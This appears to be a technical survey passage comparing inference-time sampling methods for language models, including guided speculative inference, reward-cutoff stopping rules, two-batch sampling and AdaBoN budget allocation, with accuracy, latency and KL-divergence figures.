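The two pairs of models were Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model scored the steps. The benchmarks were four sets of mathematics problems (MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and GSM8K) and MMLU-STEM, which covers science and engineering more broadly.

The table gives average accuracy for the Qwen3 pair and the time per problem, which is the published time per step multiplied by the number of steps. Reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method, keeps the draft model's step whenever that step's plain reward passes a threshold.

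| Sampler | n = 1 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, draft only | 51.5%, 4.7 s | 56.6%, 9.4 s | 58.5%, 26.4 s |
| Reward-guided speculative decoding | 57.4%, 6.0 s | 60.8%, 11.2 s | 60.9%, 27.8 s |
| Guided Speculative Inference | 61.5%, 8.4 s | 65.2%, 15.0 s | 66.9%, 33.3 s |
| Soft best-of-n, large model only | 67.5%, 13.7 s | 68.9%, 20.7 s | 69.4%, 45.1 s |

At the same n, Guided Speculative Inference takes 26% to 39% less time than soft best-of-n with the large model, and is much more accurate than either of the other methods that use the draft. But one ordinary draw from the large model is more accurate than Guided Speculative Inference with 16 candidates and takes less than half the time. Even with 256 candidates, Guided Speculative Inference is only 67.2% accurate. For this pair, it is useful mainly when 13.7 seconds is too long to wait.

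The Qwen2.5-Math results have the same pattern. Soft best-of-4 with the large model averages 61.3% in 5.8 seconds, and Guided Speculative Inference with 16 candidates averages 60.0% in 8.2 seconds. At n = 256, Guided Speculative Inference is slower than soft best-of-n with the large model because its solutions take more steps and each step takes almost as long.

Geuter and colleagues report that their method sometimes beats the large model's soft best-of-n, but the margins are small. On OlympiadBench with n = 4, for example, it scores 39.7% and the large model scores 38.1%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. The KL guarantee applies only to the version without the fallback, which is clearly less accurate at small n but keeps improving up to n = 256.

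### Stopping at the first good response

The simplest way to make fewer draws is to fix a reward cutoff and return the first response above it. If the cutoff admits the top 1/k of the base policy's responses, each draw passes with probability 1/k, so the rule takes k draws on average. As with any pass-or-fail constraint, the output is an exact sample from the base policy restricted to passing responses, and this restricted distribution has a KL divergence of log k from the base policy. The average percentile of the returned response is halfway between 1 − 1/k and 1, so the win rate against the base policy is 1 − 1/(2k).

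With k = 10, the rule takes 10 draws on average, wins 95% of comparisons and has a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n wins n/(n + 1) of its comparisons, so it needs 19 draws for the same win rate.

| Rule | Average draws | Average rounds | Win rate | KL from the base policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response in the top tenth | 10 | 10 | 95.0% | 2.30 |
| Best-of-19 | 19 | 1 | 95.0% | 2.00 |
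| Batches of ten until one reaches the top tenth, then its best response | 15.4 | 1.5 | 95.8% | 2.34 |

No rule can achieve a higher win rate with the same average number of draws. By the inequality used earlier for exact sampling, a rule that takes 10 draws on average can make no response more than 10 times as likely as it is under the base policy. Within that limit, putting all the probability on the top tenth gives the highest win rate. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) uses the same rule to set the upper limit on savings, which is 1/2 − 1/(2n) of best-of-n's draws.

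The cutoff needs fewer draws on average, but its KL divergence is higher than that of best-of-n, by a gap that approaches 0.31 nats for large k. Best-of-19 favours the very best responses but still returns some below the 90th percentile, while the cutoff excludes those and treats all the others alike. The cutoff's number of draws also varies, and 13.5% of prompts need more than 19.

Waiting time is a larger obstacle. A server can generate 19 responses in parallel, but the stopping rule requires checking each reward before drawing the next response. If a response takes five seconds, best-of-19 can finish in little more than five seconds, while the stopping rule takes 50 seconds on average. Drawing in batches of ten keeps part of the saving in draws. It takes an average of 15.4 draws in 1.5 rounds, whereas best-of-n would need about 23 draws for the same win rate.

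### Why the cutoff is hard to learn

All these figures assume that the sampler knows the reward cutoff for the top tenth. Reward scales differ between prompts, so the sampler has to estimate this cutoff, and the draws for one prompt contain less information about it than one might expect.

Suppose a rule decides when to stop using only the responses' relative ranks, then returns the best response. If rewards are continuous, the best of n responses has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), regardless of the order in which better and worse responses arrived. A rule that stops after a variable number of draws K therefore has a win rate of E[K/(K + 1)], which is at most E[K]/(E[K] + 1). Best-of-n reaches this bound when n = E[K], so stopping based on ranks alone doesn't reduce the average number of draws needed for a given win rate.

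Saving draws requires both the sizes of the rewards and some outside knowledge of their distribution. The methods below get this knowledge by assuming a shape for the distribution, learning from other prompts, or using a score that has the same meaning for every prompt. They choose by highest reward or by a cutoff, so none of them approximates the tilted policy. The density-ratio inequality still bounds each method's divergence from the base policy by log E[K] nats, where E[K] is its average number of draws for the prompt. Their other guarantees and their experiments concern average reward, computation or accuracy.

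### Assuming a shape for the best rewards

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each draw as opening a box that costs c and contains a random reward. When the reward distribution is known, the best policy is to stop at the first reward above the level τ at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost:

E[ max(r − τ, 0) ] = c.

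If r is a percentile, the left side is (1 − τ)²/2, so stopping at the first draw in the top tenth is optimal when the penalty for each draw equals half a percentage point of win rate.

For an unknown distribution, their algorithm updates its estimate of the stopping level as rewards arrive.

1. Draw a minimum number of responses.
2. Take the exponential of each reward and fit an exponential distribution to the values above the median.
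3. Use the fit to estimate the 99th percentile of reward, and convert each reward to an "acceptance rate" that reaches 1 at that percentile.
4. Compute the stopping level from an optimistic version of the fit, which guards against stopping too soon.
5. Stop if the best response so far has reached that level. Otherwise draw one more and return to step 2.

Kalayci and colleagues prove a guarantee for an idealized version of this algorithm that is given the family of distributions the rewards come from. For exponentially distributed rewards, if the algorithm's confidence limits hold, its reward minus cost falls short of the optimal policy's by at most roughly the average reward of one draw, up to logarithmic factors. This bound is loose and does not cover the practical version, which fits the tail and converts the rewards.

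The experiments used 200 prompts, four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. To reach average acceptance rates of 0.75 or higher, the adaptive rule needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than best-of-n, with the largest reductions at the highest target rates. Kalayci and colleagues chose n for best-of-n separately for each prompt, so the adaptive rule saved draws by stopping after lucky early ones, not by telling easy prompts from hard ones. However, the acceptance rate does not increase for rewards above the 99th percentile, which best-of-n often exceeds when n is large. When both methods had the same average number of draws, the adaptive rule won more than 54% of direct comparisons at most cost settings.

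*BEACON* (2025) uses a Bayesian rule to decide when to stop sampling. After each draw, it updates a posterior over the prompt's reward distribution, and it stops when the expected gain in reward from another draw no longer justifies the compute. It draws more samples when the rewards vary widely, because another draw could then improve more on the best one so far.

### Two batches and the cost of waiting

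Jacobson and colleagues limit the sampler to two batches. After the first, suppose that its best response has percentile u. A second batch of N responses raises the best percentile by an average of

N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

The sampler draws the second batch only if this gain outweighs the predicted compute for N draws and the predicted wait. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, assuming that a busy server will still be busy a few seconds later.

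For example, suppose the penalty is 0.001 per draw and 0.002 per second, in units of percentile. If the first batch took five seconds, the penalty for a second batch of ten should be about 0.02. The sampler continues if its best percentile is 0.90, because the second batch should raise it by 0.038, but stops at 0.97, where the gain should be only 0.004. If the first batch took 20 seconds, the penalty rises to 0.05 and the sampler stops at either percentile.

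The true percentile u is unknown, so a model trained on other prompts predicts it from the first batch's rewards. Jacobson and colleagues tested the method on stored rewards from 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset, with simulated waiting times. The table shows the savings at the average percentile that best-of-40 reaches. In the last three rows, one second of waiting counts as much as 100 draws.

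| Assumption about waiting time | Ignoring the first batch's time | Using it | Using it, with percentiles known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs nothing | 10.1% | 10.1% | 25.0% |
| Same for every batch size | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Partly proportional to batch size | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Proportional to batch size | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

In the first row, one-at-a-time stopping with a known cutoff would save 48.75% of the draws. Limiting the sampler to two batches reduces the saving to 25.0%, and having to estimate the percentile reduces it further to 10.1%.

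The largest practical saving, 28.2%, comes from a simulation with two favourable assumptions, that waiting times vary widely between prompts and that the first batch's time perfectly predicts the second's. Jacobson and colleagues expect real servers to fall between the second and last rows, but have not yet tested the method on one.

### Sharing a budget between prompts

A sampler that answers several prompts at once can also shift draws from prompts that need few to prompts that need more. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two pass-or-fail prompts, one that the model answers correctly 95% of the time and one that it answers correctly 5% of the time. With 25 draws for each, the expected number of prompts with a correct answer is 1.72. It rises to 1.87 if each prompt gets 10 draws and the remaining 30 go to whichever prompt still lacks a correct answer.

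For graded rewards, AdaBoN first takes a fixed number of draws for every prompt and estimates each reward distribution by smoothing the observed scores. It then assigns the remaining draws one at a time, each to the prompt whose best reward it should raise most. This allocation maximises the expected total reward if the estimated distributions are correct, because each extra draw for a prompt adds less than the one before. AdaBoN decides the whole allocation before generating any of the remaining draws, so it needs only two rounds of generation.

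Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on groups of five prompts, with an average budget of 120 draws per prompt. Each prompt first received 90 draws, and AdaBoN divided the rest among the group. Across 12 pairs of language and reward models, its median win rate against an equal split was between 54% and 62%. Win rates rose as the groups grew from 3 to 20 prompts.

The AdaBoN paper also reports that its method competes with equal splits that have 20% more draws. The evidence is a "survival time", the largest equal budget per prompt that AdaBoN still matches on average, with medians from 148 to 153. Comparing both allocations on the same sequence of draws inflates this figure. A few extra draws often produce no better response for any prompt in a batch of five, and an equal split of 120 draws per prompt matches one of N draws with probability (120/N)^5. An equal split of 120 would therefore have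 a survival time of about 148 itself. The win rates are better evidence for the method, and they indicate a modest gain.

When there is only one prompt, AdaBoN has no other prompts to divide its budget of draws among. Jacobson and colleagues point out that it then makes every draw in the budget and takes two rounds instead of one.

### Scores that mean the same on every prompt

A cutoff can be the same for all prompts if the score estimates the probability that an answer is correct. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses these estimates to set the number of draws for each question before drawing begins. For at least a 90% chance of getting a correct answer, four draws are enough if each is correct with probability 0.5, but 22 are needed if that probability is 0.1. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. The original reward model gave nearly every question a similar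 estimate, so the method first recalibrates the scores.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) uses a rule that returns the first answer whose verifier score exceeds a fixed threshold. It compares this rule, at the same average number of draws, with one that stops when an answer leads the vote by a set margin. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the threshold rule with about two draws was more accurate than voting with any number of draws. On GSM8K, where the model's answers are more often correct, the threshold rule had a significant advantage only when the budget was small.
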